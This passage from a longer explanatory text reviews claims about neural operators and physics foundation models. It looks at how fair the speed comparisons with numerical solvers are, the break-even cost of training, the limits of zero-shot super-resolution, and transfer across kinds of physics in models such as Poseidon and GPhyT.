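Anandkumar writes that neural operators have replaced solvers in many areas and run 10,000 to a million times faster. McGreivy and Hakim examined how researchers arrive at such figures in fluid mechanics and related fields. They searched for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related PDE and that compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82 published by April 2023. Researchers claimed to beat the solver in 76 of these, reported doing worse in four and had mixed results in two.

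They judged the 76 positive articles by two rules. An article had to compare the network and the solver at either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver had to be an efficient one for the problem. Without the first rule, a solver on a coarse grid could count as hundreds of times faster than the same solver on a fine grid. Sixty articles (79 percent) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 (18 percent) passed. The articles that passed tended to report smaller improvements.

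McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solver outperformed the network in seven. One of the other three was the original FNO. Li and colleagues had described it as up to 1,000 times faster than a solver, but it was only seven times faster than an efficient solver that used a very coarse grid and had similar accuracy. DeepONet's 24-fold advantage on a problem with a moving wave became a tenfold disadvantage.

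McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 95 percent mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. However, the two graded the articles themselves, and their review does not cover the newest models. It also excludes weather, climate, inverse problems and the flow of water through rock.

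The fusion paper was one of the 60. Its solver took 160 processor-hours for a two-dimensional simulation on a 200 × 200 grid, so a million-fold speed-up implies a prediction in about 0.6 seconds. The researchers had not tried a coarser, faster simulation with the same error as the FNO. McGreivy and Hakim also suspect that the solver used a type of time step that is inefficient for this problem, but did not test this. The FNO is clearly fast, but nobody knows how much of the million-fold speed-up would remain in a fair comparison.

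FourCastNet's speed figures also vary widely. Pathak and colleagues reported a 45,000-fold speedup over the IFS, measured in computer time. A second paper with the same main title, by Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), reported 80,000 for the time to a finished forecast. The figure for FourCastNet 3 is 60, partly because the model is larger and partly because its developers compare different quantities. They compare one minute on one graphics processor with about an hour on 96 conventional processors. Counting processor-hours instead would give a factor of 5,760, although a graphics processor is much more powerful.

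The factor of 60 may be the smallest, but it is the most convincing because FourCastNet 3's ensemble forecasts were more accurate than those of the IFS, one of the best numerical models available. Running the IFS on a coarser grid would make it faster but less accurate, so the comparison would be no fairer.

### The break-even point

Even a fair speed comparison leaves out the time needed to create training data and train the network. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, calculate how many simulations an engineer must need before a network saves time overall:

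N* = B / (C_solver − C_network)

B is the time spent producing the training data and training the network. C_solver is the time for one simulation with the fastest solver setting that matches the network's accuracy, and C_network is the time for one prediction. If the solver is as fast as the network at equal accuracy, the network never saves enough time to make up for B.

They measured these times on one type of graphics processor for eight networks and several fluid and chemical problems. The hardest was BreakFlow, a set of simulations of fluid flowing past rectangular obstacles, each of which took an average of 136.9 seconds. For an economical version of the FNO called FFNO, the calculation with their largest budget is as follows:

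- 1,250 training simulations at 136.9 seconds each take about 171,000 seconds.
- Training the network takes another 249,000 seconds, so B is 420,000 seconds, or 4.9 days.
- A prediction takes a small fraction of a second, and making the solver even slightly faster would make it less accurate than the network. Each prediction therefore saves almost the full 136.9 seconds.
- Dividing 420,000 by 136.9 gives a break-even point of about 3,070 simulations.

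An engineer with 1,000 designs to test would need 1.6 days with the solver. Training a network and using it instead would take over three days longer. For 10,000 designs, the solver would need almost 16 days and the network about five.

On a simple two-dimensional flow in a periodic box, a simulation takes only 0.04 seconds. FFNO would need more than 1.6 million predictions there to repay a training budget of 64,000 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty within each type of problem and found that harder versions favoured the network:

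| Problem | Version | FFNO's average error | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rippling flame fronts | One dimension | 0.17% | Never |
| | Two dimensions | 0.18% | 7.3 million |
| | Three dimensions | 0.20% | 94,000 |
| Reacting chemicals | 25 time steps | 0.3% | 2.5 million |
| | 200 time steps | 3.9% | 396,000 |
| Flow past obstacles | Reynolds number 10 to 40 | 0.4% | 8,800 |
| | Reynolds number 90 to 160 | 28.4% | 2,500 |

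The Reynolds number compares a fluid's tendency to keep moving with the effect of its viscosity, and flows with a higher number are more likely to form eddies. The solver's running time grows much faster than the network's as problems get harder. This supports using neural operators for large industrial simulations, which take far longer than any of these tests.

But the network's error also rises with difficulty in all three problems, although only slightly for the flame fronts. A low break-even point is of little use to an engineer who cannot accept an error of 28 percent. Across all the BreakFlow tests, FFNO's average error was 11 percent, but its worst error was more than five times the size of the correct solution. Matching the solver to the network's worst error instead of its average raises the break-even point from about 3,070 simulations to 28,000. The budgets also leave out the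 time spent trying different network settings, which can be considerable.

Neural weather models can quickly save as much energy as their training used, because forecasters need so many simulations. Training the 2022 FourCastNet took about as much energy as a 10-day IFS forecast with 50 ensemble members, and each FourCastNet forecast uses about one 12,000th of the energy of an IFS forecast. Replacing about 50 IFS forecasts, or a single ensemble, therefore saves the energy used in training. This comparison somewhat favors FourCastNet, which was less accurate than the IFS after the third day.

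Training FourCastNet 3 took 89,600 processor-hours, as many as about 930 IFS forecasts at 96 processor-hours each. A centre that runs a 50-member ensemble twice a day would produce that many forecasts in nine or ten days. If an hour on a graphics processor cost ten times as much as one on a conventional processor, the training would cost as much as about three months of these forecasts. Neither estimate includes the computing used to produce ERA5, for which ECMWF ran a numerical model over decades of observations. Weather researchers can download ERA5 for free, whereas an engineer with a new kind of device usually has to pay for the training simulations.

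## 2023 to 2026: does one model work at every resolution?

A model that could train on coarse grids and predict on fine ones would save a lot of computing. Developers have often presented this as one of the main advantages of neural operators. Li and colleagues showed an example in 2020, and Caltech quotes Anandkumar as saying that with them "you don't have to make discrete approximations that could then be wrong" between the grid points. In a 2026 study, she, Pincha and colleagues are more cautious, writing that a trained model works at other resolutions "in principle".

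### A finer grid or finer detail?

The claim that one model works at every resolution can mean two things. The first is discretisation invariance, which means that the same weights run on any grid and the outputs converge as the grid gets finer. The second is that the model correctly predicts detail too fine for its training grid to represent. Discretisation invariance doesn't guarantee this second property, which is what people usually hope for from zero-shot super-resolution.

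Suppose an engineer trains a single linear Fourier layer for the heated ring on 16 points, which can represent waves with up to 8 cycles. The engineer then runs it on 64 points with a starting temperature that includes a 10-cycle wave. The layer has no multiplier for this wave, so the output omits it. The output has converged, because it hardly changes on even finer grids, but it is wrong until the true 10-cycle wave has faded.

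In *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, Subedi and Tewari (2026) point out that researchers sometimes confuse discretisation invariance with super-resolution. Discretisation invariance concerns how finely the engineer samples the input function, while super-resolution concerns how accurate the output is at points where the training data did not include the correct answers.

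### How aliasing changes the output

A network can also give different results on two grids for waves that both grids can represent. The cause is aliasing, which usually begins at the nonlinear functions. Take the wave sin(6πx), which has three cycles, and square it:

sin²(6πx) = ½ − ½ cos(12πx)

The new wave has six cycles. Here are its values on part of a 16-point grid, next to those of a wave with two cycles:

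| Position | 0 | 1/16 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 4/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(12πx), six cycles | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 |
| cos(4πx), two cycles | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |

An 8-point grid has only every other column, and the two waves are identical in those columns. The same is true around the rest of the ring.

Suppose that the next Fourier layer leaves waves with up to three cycles unchanged and removes all others. On 8 points, the Fourier transform represents the new wave as a two-cycle wave, so the layer keeps it and the output is ½ − ½ cos(4πx), which varies between 0 and 1. On 16 points, the transform correctly represents the wave with six cycles, so the layer removes it and the output is ½ everywhere. The same weights and input therefore produce different functions at the two resolutions.

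On every grid finer than 16 points the output is also ½, so these layers do converge.

### A stricter requirement

Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues (2023) argued in *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators* that convergence is too weak a requirement, because it allows any amount of disagreement on the grids engineers use. They instead proposed representation equivalence, which requires a network's outputs on any two grids to describe exactly the same function, as long as both grids are fine enough to represent the functions involved.

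Squaring meets this requirement if the output grid has twice as many points as the input grid. The Fourier step in an FNO also meets it, since it creates no new waves. Some nonlinear functions do not, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It puts a kink in its output, and a kink contains waves of every frequency, so no finite grid can represent the result exactly. The resulting errors can grow from layer to layer.

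To measure the effect, Bartolucci and colleagues used functions with at most 30 cycles, which 61 points are enough to represent. They trained several networks on 61 points and compared the outputs on other grids. The outputs of an ordinary convolutional network and an FNO changed with the grid. A convolutional neural operator (CNO) switches to a finer grid for each nonlinear function and then switches back. Its outputs stayed the same on grids with more than 61 points but changed on grids with fewer. The training pairs were random, so the experiment tested consistency, not how well the networks learn physics.

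Inconsistency between grids can also break symmetries. Shifting the starting temperature around a uniform ring should shift the later temperature by the same distance. Across four FNOs, the error in this shift rose with the inconsistency, from 11 to 104 percent as the inconsistency rose from 10 to 99 percent.

Bartolucci and colleagues found that training can remove much of this inconsistency. They penalised the difference between the FNO's output on 61 points and its output on a randomly chosen grid of up to 121 points. With enough weight on the penalty, the inconsistency almost disappeared, even on grids finer than 121 points, and the training error stayed small. However, a model can be perfectly consistent and still lack fine detail, like the ring layer that discards the 10-cycle wave.

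### Tests on physical problems

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested accuracy directly. They trained FNOs on water seeping through rock, Burgers' equation and a turbulent two-dimensional flow, each at four resolutions, and then tested every network at all four. These are the mean squared errors for the rock problem, in units of 0.0001 and averaged over three training runs:

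| Training grid | Tested on 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Each network did best on its own training grid. The one trained on 16 × 16 points had a squared error 5.6 times as large on the finest grid, so its typical error was about 2.4 times as large. Moving to coarser grids was just as harmful. In the turbulent flow, the networks also added false fine detail, which built up with each step of a rollout.

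Lost detail does not fully explain these errors. In one experiment, Sakarvadia and colleagues filtered the rock data so that it contained no waves with more than 8 cycles, then changed only the number of points. The networks only had to give the same answer at more or fewer points, but they produced waves with more than 8 cycles. In another experiment, the grid stayed at 128 × 128 points while the amount of fine detail in the data changed. The errors in the fine waves grew as the test data became less like the training data.

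They then looked for a remedy that would not need fine training data:

- Adding the PDE residual to the loss made the error larger, and more so when the residual had more weight. Li and colleagues had reduced errors by computing the residual on a finer grid than the data, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up.
- Giving the FNO the CNO's treatment of nonlinear functions did not stop the errors from rising on other grids, and neither did changing the number of modes. Aliasing inside the layers was therefore not the only cause.
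- A CNO trained on 16 × 16 points predicted waves with up to 8 cycles well but, by design, almost nothing finer. In the turbulent flow, where most of the energy is in large eddies, its average error was still lower than the FNO's.

Sakarvadia and colleagues concluded that a new resolution is like any other unfamiliar input. There is no reason to expect a network trained on only one grid to be accurate on others.

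### Training on several resolutions

The paper's own remedy was to mix resolutions in the training data. Networks trained on two resolutions usually did well on those two but did not consistently improve on the others. Training on equal numbers of examples at all four resolutions reduced the errors at all four, and the results remained competitive when most of the examples were coarse.

This can save a lot of storage and training time. With 90 percent of the examples on the coarsest grid, the data for the turbulent flow took up 96 percent less space than on the finest grid alone, and training took 9.6 hours instead of 21.9. For the rock problem, training time fell from about 20 minutes to 3. For Burgers' equation, which has only one space dimension, training time hardly changed.

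The savings might be harder to achieve in a real project. Sakarvadia and colleagues made their coarse examples by removing points from fine simulations, so the remaining values kept the accuracy of the fine simulations. An engineer who runs the solver on a coarse grid to save time also gets larger errors.

Mixed training is also no longer zero-shot, since the network has seen fine examples. The successful mixtures included every resolution in the test, so the results do not show how well the networks would perform on a fifth, finer grid. For example, the U-Net that Berner and colleagues trained on three resolutions lost accuracy on finer grids.

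### Converting other network designs

Berner and colleagues prefer to build consistency into the network, because a training set can cover only a finite number of resolutions. Their paper came out a few months before the one by Sakarvadia and colleagues, and a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The paper gives a recipe for turning familiar network designs into neural operators. The engineer works out which continuous operation an ordinary layer approximates, then writes a version of the layer that accounts for the grid spacing. This usually means setting the layer's reach as a physical distance and multiplying each point's contribution by its quadrature weight, which is the length, area or volume that the point represents.

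**Convolutions.** Suppose a convolutional layer has learned the weights 1, 2 and 1 on a rod with points 2 centimetres apart. For a spacing of 1 centimetre, the engineer fills in the weights along straight lines, which gives ½, 1, 1½, 2, 1½, 1 and ½. Each point now represents half as much of the rod, so the layer also halves every weight. If the temperature is 10 °C everywhere, both versions give 40. This works even on a network that is already trained. Filling in the weights with waves instead of straight lines leads to the Fourier layer.

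**Graph layers.** Many graph networks link each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, which get closer as the grid gets finer. The converted layer instead links each point to all the points within a fixed distance, as the graph kernel network does. It also needs quadrature weights when the points are unevenly spaced. Suppose three sensors in the hot half of a rod read 90 °C and one in the cold half reads 10 °C. The plain average is 70 °C, but weighting the two halves equally gives 50 °C. For scattered points on a surface, a program can join them into triangles and calculate the weights from the triangles' areas.

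**Attention.** An attention layer compares each point with all the others, so it covers the whole region on any grid. The converted version is

g(y) = Σ K(f(xᵢ), f(y)) v(f(xᵢ)) Δᵢ / Σ K(f(xᵢ), f(y)) Δᵢ

where f is the input function, K determines how much the point xᵢ contributes to the output at y, v is a learned function of the value at xᵢ, and Δᵢ is the quadrature weight. On an evenly spaced grid all the Δᵢ are equal and cancel out, so ordinary attention already converges. On an uneven grid, crowded regions would count too much without them. The network also needs each point's coordinates, because its position in the list changes with the grid. Transformers for images usually group a fixed number of pixels into a patch, and this step has the same problem as an ordinary convolution.

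Layers that process each point separately, such as nonlinear functions, need no conversion. They can still cause aliasing, so following the recipe makes a network converge but doesn't make its outputs identical on every grid.

### Why the test results differ

Berner and colleagues tested the recipe on the stirred fluid described earlier, with 10,000 training examples on a 128 × 128 grid. An FNO had about the same error on coarser and finer grids. OFormer, an attention-based design to which they had added a Fourier layer, did too, but it ran out of memory on the finest grid. Interpolating the weights of a U-Net made it less sensitive to the grid but still left large errors. Resampling every input to 128 × 128 points and the output back to the original grid also gave consistent results, but they were less accurate because resampling removed fine detail from the input. Caltech reports that the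 researchers also tested flow through porous materials. Across the tests, neural operators trained on 128 × 128 points stayed accurate on 64 × 64 and 256 × 256.

Both groups tested FNOs on fluids and on flow through porous materials, and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Coarse training grids probably explain part of the difference. The worst super-resolution result in the rock table comes from training on 16 × 16 points, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that at least some of the training data must be fine enough to capture the physics. But coarse grids can't explain all of it, since Sakarvadia and colleagues also saw errors rise between 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 points, and found false detail in a turbulent flow after training on 255 × 255.

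They also measured errors differently. Sakarvadia and colleagues focused mainly on the error at each frequency, whereas Berner and colleagues reported one overall error. Fine waves are usually weak, so a prediction can get them badly wrong with little effect on the overall error. This may not matter to an engineer who wants a chip's average temperature, but it matters much more to one who needs derivatives, which magnify errors in fine waves.

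Berner and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for super-resolution. They show that

error on a new grid ≤ approximation error + optimisation error + 2 × discretisation error on the training grid + discretisation error on the new grid

The approximation error is the error of the best possible network of the given design, and the optimisation error is the gap between that network and the trained one. If all the terms are small, predictions on the new grid are accurate. However, the optimisation error covers the whole function, including the places between the training points. Training on a coarse grid doesn't measure the error there, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a small optimisation error.

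### What coarse data cannot determine

Subedi and Tewari proved that the error between grid points can stay large no matter how many training examples there are. In their example, the output at each place is an easily calculated number multiplied by either +1 or −1. The signs are the same for every input but follow no pattern from place to place. One training example is enough to learn all the signs on the training grid, but more examples on that grid give no information about the signs between its points. An FNO trained on 128 points had an error of 0.7 percent on that grid, 96 percent on 256 points and 123 percent on 512.

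No real temperature jumps about like this. Subedi and Tewari also proved that super-resolution can work if the outputs are smooth enough. In the simplest case, a function of one variable on a region of length 1 has a slope of at most c, and the training grid has N evenly spaced points. Then

mean squared error on a finer grid ≤ 2 × mean squared error on the training grid + 8c²/N²

The last term depends on the training grid but not on how fine the new grid is. With 128 training points and a maximum slope of 1, it is about 0.0005, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02. For a steep front with a slope of 100, it is 4.9, which guarantees nothing if the temperature only ranges from 0 to 1. The network's predictions must also stay within the slope limit, and ordinary training doesn't enforce this between the training points.

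Solutions of many equations for heat and for flow through rock are smooth enough for a theorem of this kind, but shock waves are not. Subedi and Tewari trained an FNO on Burgers' equation without viscosity, whose solutions form shocks. The FNO's error was 5.8 percent on the 128-point training grid, 16 percent on 256 points and 20 percent on 512, with the largest errors near the shocks.

A neural operator trained only on chip simulations with a grid spacing of 1 millimetre can still predict the temperature every quarter of a millimetre. The predictions should be reasonable where the temperature varies smoothly, although it would be wise to check a few with a solver. Predicting a hot spot half a millimetre wide takes more information, either from some simulations fine enough to show such spots or from an equation applied on a finer grid during training. Without that information, many temperature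 patterns fit the coarse data equally well, and no network design can determine which is correct.

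## 2022 to 2026: one model for many kinds of physics

Each surrogate described so far learns one problem. FourCastNet forecasts the weather, but an engineer who wants to predict the temperature of a chip needs new examples and a new network. Developers of language models instead start by training one large model on many kinds of text, a stage known as pretraining. People then use the model for many tasks, sometimes after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of one task. Such a model is called a foundation model. Several groups have tried to build one for physics, and Accelerated Understanding also trains a single model on several kinds of physics.

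Pretraining is attractive mainly because training data takes a long time to generate. The 1,250 training simulations of flow past obstacles in the break-even calculation took two days to run. If a pretrained model needed only 20 simulations, running them would take about 46 minutes.

### Shared terms

Many PDEs contain the same few terms. When water flows along a pipe at speed v and carries heat with it, the temperature follows

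u_t + v u_x = δ u_xx

The advection term, v u_x, moves the temperature profile along the pipe, and δ u_xx spreads it out. Dropping v u_x gives the heat equation, while dropping δ u_xx gives the equation for a wave that travels without changing shape. Larger systems of equations combine these terms with others, such as buoyancy, and many express the same conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy.

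A network that has learned the parts separately might therefore learn the combination quickly. McCabe, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2023) tested this on the pipe equation in *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models*. They pretrained a Transformer on 100,000 simulations of advection alone and 100,000 of spreading alone, then fine-tuned it on simulations with both. It reached much lower errors with far fewer combined simulations than a network trained from scratch, and it remained more accurate over a range from 16 to 100,000 examples.

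### Different variables, scales and laws

Besides the terms in their equations, real problems differ in their variables, boundaries and scales. A chip simulation has one temperature field, while a gas has pressure, density and velocity. Some simulated regions have walls, and in others whatever leaves one side re-enters on the opposite side. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* that a general model of fluids would have to cover flows in tiny channels, over micrometres and milliseconds, as well as flows in the atmosphere, over kilometres and hours.

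The same starting state can also lead to different outcomes. If a wave with one cycle on the heated ring starts at height 1, its height after one unit of time is 0.674 if ν is 0.01 and 0.454 if ν is 0.02. One snapshot of the wave isn't enough to tell which material the ring is made of, but two are. If the height fell from 1 to 0.674 in the last step, it will fall to 0.454 in the next, and a network can work this out without being given ν or the equation.

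Engineers can therefore give the model either a full description of the problem or several recent snapshots from which it infers the rest. The second approach resembles in-context learning, in which language models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

### Multiple physics pretraining

McCabe and colleagues used the second approach for their main model, which predicts the next snapshot from the previous 16. They trained it on two-dimensional simulations from PDEBench, a public collection released in 2022. The simulations cover shallow water, reacting chemicals, and both compressible and incompressible fluids.

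To put different quantities on a common scale, the program subtracts each field's average and divides by its typical variation, then reverses this on the output. Each physical variable also has its own learned list of numbers. At every point, the program multiplies these lists by the values of the variables and adds them up:

e(x, t) = u(x, t) e_u + v(x, t) e_v + p(x, t) e_p

Here u and v are velocities, p is the pressure, and e_u, e_v and e_p are the learned lists. The rest of the network receives only e, so it can have the same weights for every kind of physics. Adding a variable requires only one new list at the input and another at the output.

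The models had between 7.6 million and 409 million weights. For the version with 116 million, McCabe and colleagues compared training on one system with training on all of them. The table gives the error of a single prediction step, next to that of an FNO of similar size:

| Model | Shallow water | Reacting chemicals | Gas, Mach 1 | Gas, Mach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO, one system | 0.25% | 6.0% | 14.5% | 19.8% |
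| Transformer, one system | 0.05% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Transformer, all systems | 0.24% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Transformer, all systems, then fine-tuned | 0.04% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Shared training made the error on shallow water five times as large, hardly changed the error on chemicals and reduced the error on gas. Fine-tuning then gave the lowest error in every column, though only by a little for shallow water. Before fine-tuning, shared training had removed almost all of the Transformer's lead over the FNO on shallow water. On chemicals and gas, that lead is much larger than the effect of shared training, so most of it comes from the Transformer's design and how the researchers trained the model.

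The training data include gas at several viscosities and speeds, so the improvement on gas may come partly from extra examples of the same equation. In a stricter test, the researchers removed all the compressible gas data from pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on small sets of gas simulations, one fairly similar to the incompressible flows and one far more turbulent. With few examples, the model did much better on both than a network trained from scratch. It also beat a Transformer pretrained on ordinary video, although that Transformer did surprisingly well for a model that had never trained on a simulation.

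Pretraining on two-dimensional data helped less with three-dimensional problems. McCabe and colleagues extended their smallest model to three-dimensional gas flow by repeating its filters along the third axis. Pretraining reduced the error from 9.8 to 9.4 percent on turbulent flows and from 29.9 to 26.4 percent on a smaller set with random starting states. They did not call their model a foundation model, because they considered the training data too uniform. The model works only on evenly spaced grids.

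### Each variable as a unit

A Transformer for images usually divides a map into patches and compares them with one another. Rahman, George and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Codomain Attention Neural Operators for Solving Multiphysics PDEs*, divided the input by physical variable instead. In their model, CoDA-NO, each unit is a complete function, such as the pressure everywhere. The influence of variable m on variable j depends on the integral

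∫ q_j(x) k_m(x) dx

where Fourier layers compute q_j from variable j and k_m from variable m. Three variables require nine of these integrals, however fine the grid. Because they are integrals over the region, their values converge as the grid gets finer. CoDA-NO is therefore both a Transformer and a neural operator, and Anandkumar is one of its developers.

Pretraining needs only snapshots of the fields. The program sets parts of some fields to zero, blanks out others entirely, and trains the network to restore them. An engineer can then add a variable by training a small new encoder for it and a new output module.

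Rahman and colleagues pretrained the model on the velocity of a fluid and fine-tuned it on convection, where temperature is a new variable. In another experiment, they pretrained it on flow past a rigid strap and fine-tuned it on flow past an elastic one, which adds the strap's movement. These are the errors on the new problems, with the strap results averaged over three runs:

| New problem | Training examples | Best other design | CoDA-NO, no pretraining | CoDA-NO, pretrained on fluid |
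|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 5 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| | 25 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Elastic strap | 5 | 0.121 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| | 25 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| | 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

For convection, pretraining reduced the error by three-quarters or more. With stronger heating the benefit was smaller, and with 25 examples the error fell only from 0.040 to 0.029. For the elastic strap, pretraining on the fluid alone made little difference, and CoDA-NO's advantage came mainly from its design. Rahman and colleagues report errors 36.8 percent lower on average than the best competitor's, but none of the competitors was pretrained.

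CoDA-NO has 43 million weights, fewer than GINO's 60 million in the same tests, but it took 0.44 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.012 for GINO. *PDE-Transformer* (2025) also gives each physical variable its own units, but divides them into patches of space and time. On a collection of 16 types of PDE, it outperformed Transformers designed for images.

### Poseidon

The strongest evidence for transfer to new equations comes from Herde, Raonić and colleagues (2024), in *Poseidon*. They pretrained Transformers with 21 million, 158 million and 629 million weights on 77,840 simulations with 11 snapshots each. The simulations covered only two sets of equations, one for compressible gas and one for incompressible fluid.

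The researchers got more training examples from these simulations by using every snapshot as a starting state. This works because the fluid's state at time 3 determines its state at time 7, just as its state at time 0 does. Each simulation's 11 snapshots make 66 pairs, counting each snapshot paired with itself, which gives about 5.1 million training examples across all the simulations. Poseidon takes the time between the two snapshots in a pair as an input, so it can predict a distant time in one step.

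They then fine-tuned it on 15 new problems. On the median problem, the largest model needed about 20 examples to match an FNO trained from scratch on 1,024. But a convolutional neural operator and a network with Poseidon's design, both also trained from scratch, beat the FNO on almost every problem. Poseidon typically needed about a tenth as many examples as those two did.

Nine of the problems involved physics absent from pretraining. For two problems based on the wave equation, the FNO needed 46 to 62 times as many examples as Poseidon. This is less surprising given that gas carries sound waves, but the network still had to apply what it had learned to a different equation. The benefit was much larger on some problems that used the same fluid equations as pretraining with new starting states, reaching a factor of almost 900. It was smallest for steady flow around an aerofoil, where Poseidon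 needed about a third as many examples as the FNO. The convolutional neural operator, with no pretraining, needed less than a fifth as many as the FNO.

The variety of the training data mattered too. Herde and colleagues trained one model on half of the simulations of every type and another on the same number of simulations from only three of the six types. The second model did worse on 10 of the 15 problems. They say scientists don't yet know why so few equations can prepare a model for unrelated ones.

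### The General Physics Transformer

Poseidon still needs fine-tuning for each new problem. Wiesner and colleagues wanted a model that would need none, so they built the General Physics Transformer (GPhyT), which infers the physics from four input snapshots. They trained it on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, some from The Well and some they made to add obstacles, heated solids and pairs of fluids in porous rock. During training they skipped up to seven snapshots at a time, so that the model had to infer from its input how fast things were changing.

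The network computes a rate of change, and a conventional time-stepping rule uses this rate to compute the next snapshot. The network also receives the slopes of the input fields, which helps it follow sharp fronts.

The researchers compared GPhyT with an ordinary U-Net and three multi-physics Transformers: MPP (the model by McCabe and colleagues), Poseidon and DPOT, which includes Fourier layers. They trained all five on the same data to predict one step ahead. GPhyT had the lowest error on every type of physics except gas with shock waves. DPOT came second overall, with a median squared error seven times GPhyT's, so its typical error was about 2.6 times as large. The U-Net beat Poseidon and MPP.

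These models differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show that attention was responsible. For instance, Poseidon receives only one snapshot. The comparison also did not include an FNO, and Gopakumar and colleagues found that predicting a rate of change greatly improved one.

Over 24 steps, GPhyT's lead disappeared, and Poseidon was slightly more accurate towards the end. Wiesner and colleagues write that no model in the comparison was capable of making high-fidelity predictions over this many steps, "let alone replacing numerical solvers". They describe GPhyT's predictions for unfamiliar systems as physically plausible. A plausible flow may have the right kinds of eddies and shocks in the wrong places, which is not accurate enough for an engineer who needs to know the pressure on a particular wing.

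### Where the Transformers save computation

MPP, Poseidon and GPhyT are Transformers, and CoDA-NO and DPOT are partly Transformers. Full attention between all the points of a simulation would take too much computation, so these models use various shortcuts, each of which can reduce accuracy.

Grouping 16 × 16 points into one patch turns a 128 × 128 grid into 64 units. The network then has to encode all the detail inside each patch in one list of numbers. Patches also make the network sensitive to the grid, as ordinary convolutions do.

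**Restricted attention.** With 16 snapshots of that grid there are 1,024 patches, and full attention compares about a million pairs. MPP compares each patch only with those in the same row, in the same column, or at the same place in other snapshots, which makes about 33,000 comparisons. Information passes between other patches in several steps. McCabe and colleagues say they accepted some loss of accuracy so that they could handle larger problems. Poseidon compares patches within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. Wiesner and colleagues kept full attention across space and time because they expected turbulence and shocks to need it. In their tests, Poseidon failed to reproduce the fine detail of shock waves.

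**Compressed representations.** Transolver sorts the points of a mesh into a small number of groups, averages the features in each, applies attention to the averages and passes the results back to the points. *CIS-Transolver* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other designs on air flow around cars, a single kind of physics. Transolver's error for the pressure on a car's surface was 15 percent, against 39 percent for Geo-FNO and 51 percent for GINO. Averaging can lose rapid changes near mirrors and wheels, so the paper's own version keeps a separate record of local differences between layers. It reduced the overall error by an average of 9 percent, and the error in fine detail by 16 percent, compared with the best earlier design on each of five tasks. The researchers ran these comparisons themselves, and GINO and Geo-FNO might have done better with other settings.

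**Step-by-step prediction.** MPP and GPhyT predict one short step and repeat, which takes less memory than handling a whole trajectory at once but lets errors build up. A 2026 benchmark of five models confirmed that a low error on the first step does not guarantee a good rollout. Poseidon had the highest average first-step error, 7.2 percent, but its average error over ten steps was about twice that. DPOT's first-step error was 1.9 percent, and its ten-step average was more than four times as high. For MORPH, another multi-physics model, the ten-step average was about nine times the first-step error.

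### Walrus and The Well

In late 2025, Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that includes scientists at the Flatiron Institute in New York, announced a larger effort called Walrus, a model that covers fluids and systems that behave like them. McCabe is its lead developer. The training data come from The Well, which the collaboration also put together. According to the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words*, these data cover 19 scenarios and 63 physical fields, from merging neutron stars to sound waves and layers of the Earth's atmosphere.

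Walrus should be most useful to scientists who have little data or who aren't sure which existing model suits their problem. Physics that is new in one field may be familiar in another, and McCabe hopes a broadly trained model can connect the two fields. The announcement gives examples of what Walrus can simulate, from exploding stars to the movement of bacteria, but no error figures.

The Well has also become a standard benchmark for comparing designs. Its simulations all use uniform grids and constant time steps, and its datasets range from 6.9 gigabytes to 5.1 terabytes. The usual score is the typical error divided by the natural variation of the field, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1 and a perfect model scores 0.

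In their October 2026 study, Pincha and colleagues improved most of the published FNO scores on The Well by tuning, even though their FNOs received one snapshot as input and the earlier models received up to four. Longer training can change the scores further, since seven of their 17 training runs were still improving at the 12-hour limit. For sound waves in a maze, the researchers then allowed 36 hours and chose new settings, which improved the score from 0.023 to 0.005. That beats the best published score, about 0.016 from a convolutional network, though that network might also improve with as much time and tuning.

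Some tasks remained hard. The tuned FNO scored 0.34 on exploding stars and 0.37 on the aftermath of a neutron star merger, and no published model did much better. All the scores are for a single step, not a rollout.

Each tuned FNO was also trained on only one task, so the study does not test transfer. But the best number of Fourier modes varied so much between tasks that a single FNO for all of The Well would have too few modes for some kinds of physics or more than it needs for others.

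### Testing under unfamiliar conditions

In May 2026, Chu, Liu and colleagues tested transfer more systematically in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* They compared DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon on eight equations. For each model, they fine-tuned three pretrained sizes and trained one version from scratch. Every version predicted ten snapshots from the preceding five.

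The researchers varied two conditions. One was the complexity of the starting state. The other was how much the system changed between snapshots, which they controlled by skipping some. For the wave on the ring, skipping every other snapshot would change the decay per step from 0.674 to 0.454. With five levels of each condition, there were 25 combinations, and the models trained on only three. The researchers also made three training sets of the same size, with different shares of simple and complex cases. These are the average errors over all models and equations:

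| Test conditions | Mostly simple training | Balanced training | Mostly complex training |
|---|---|---|---|
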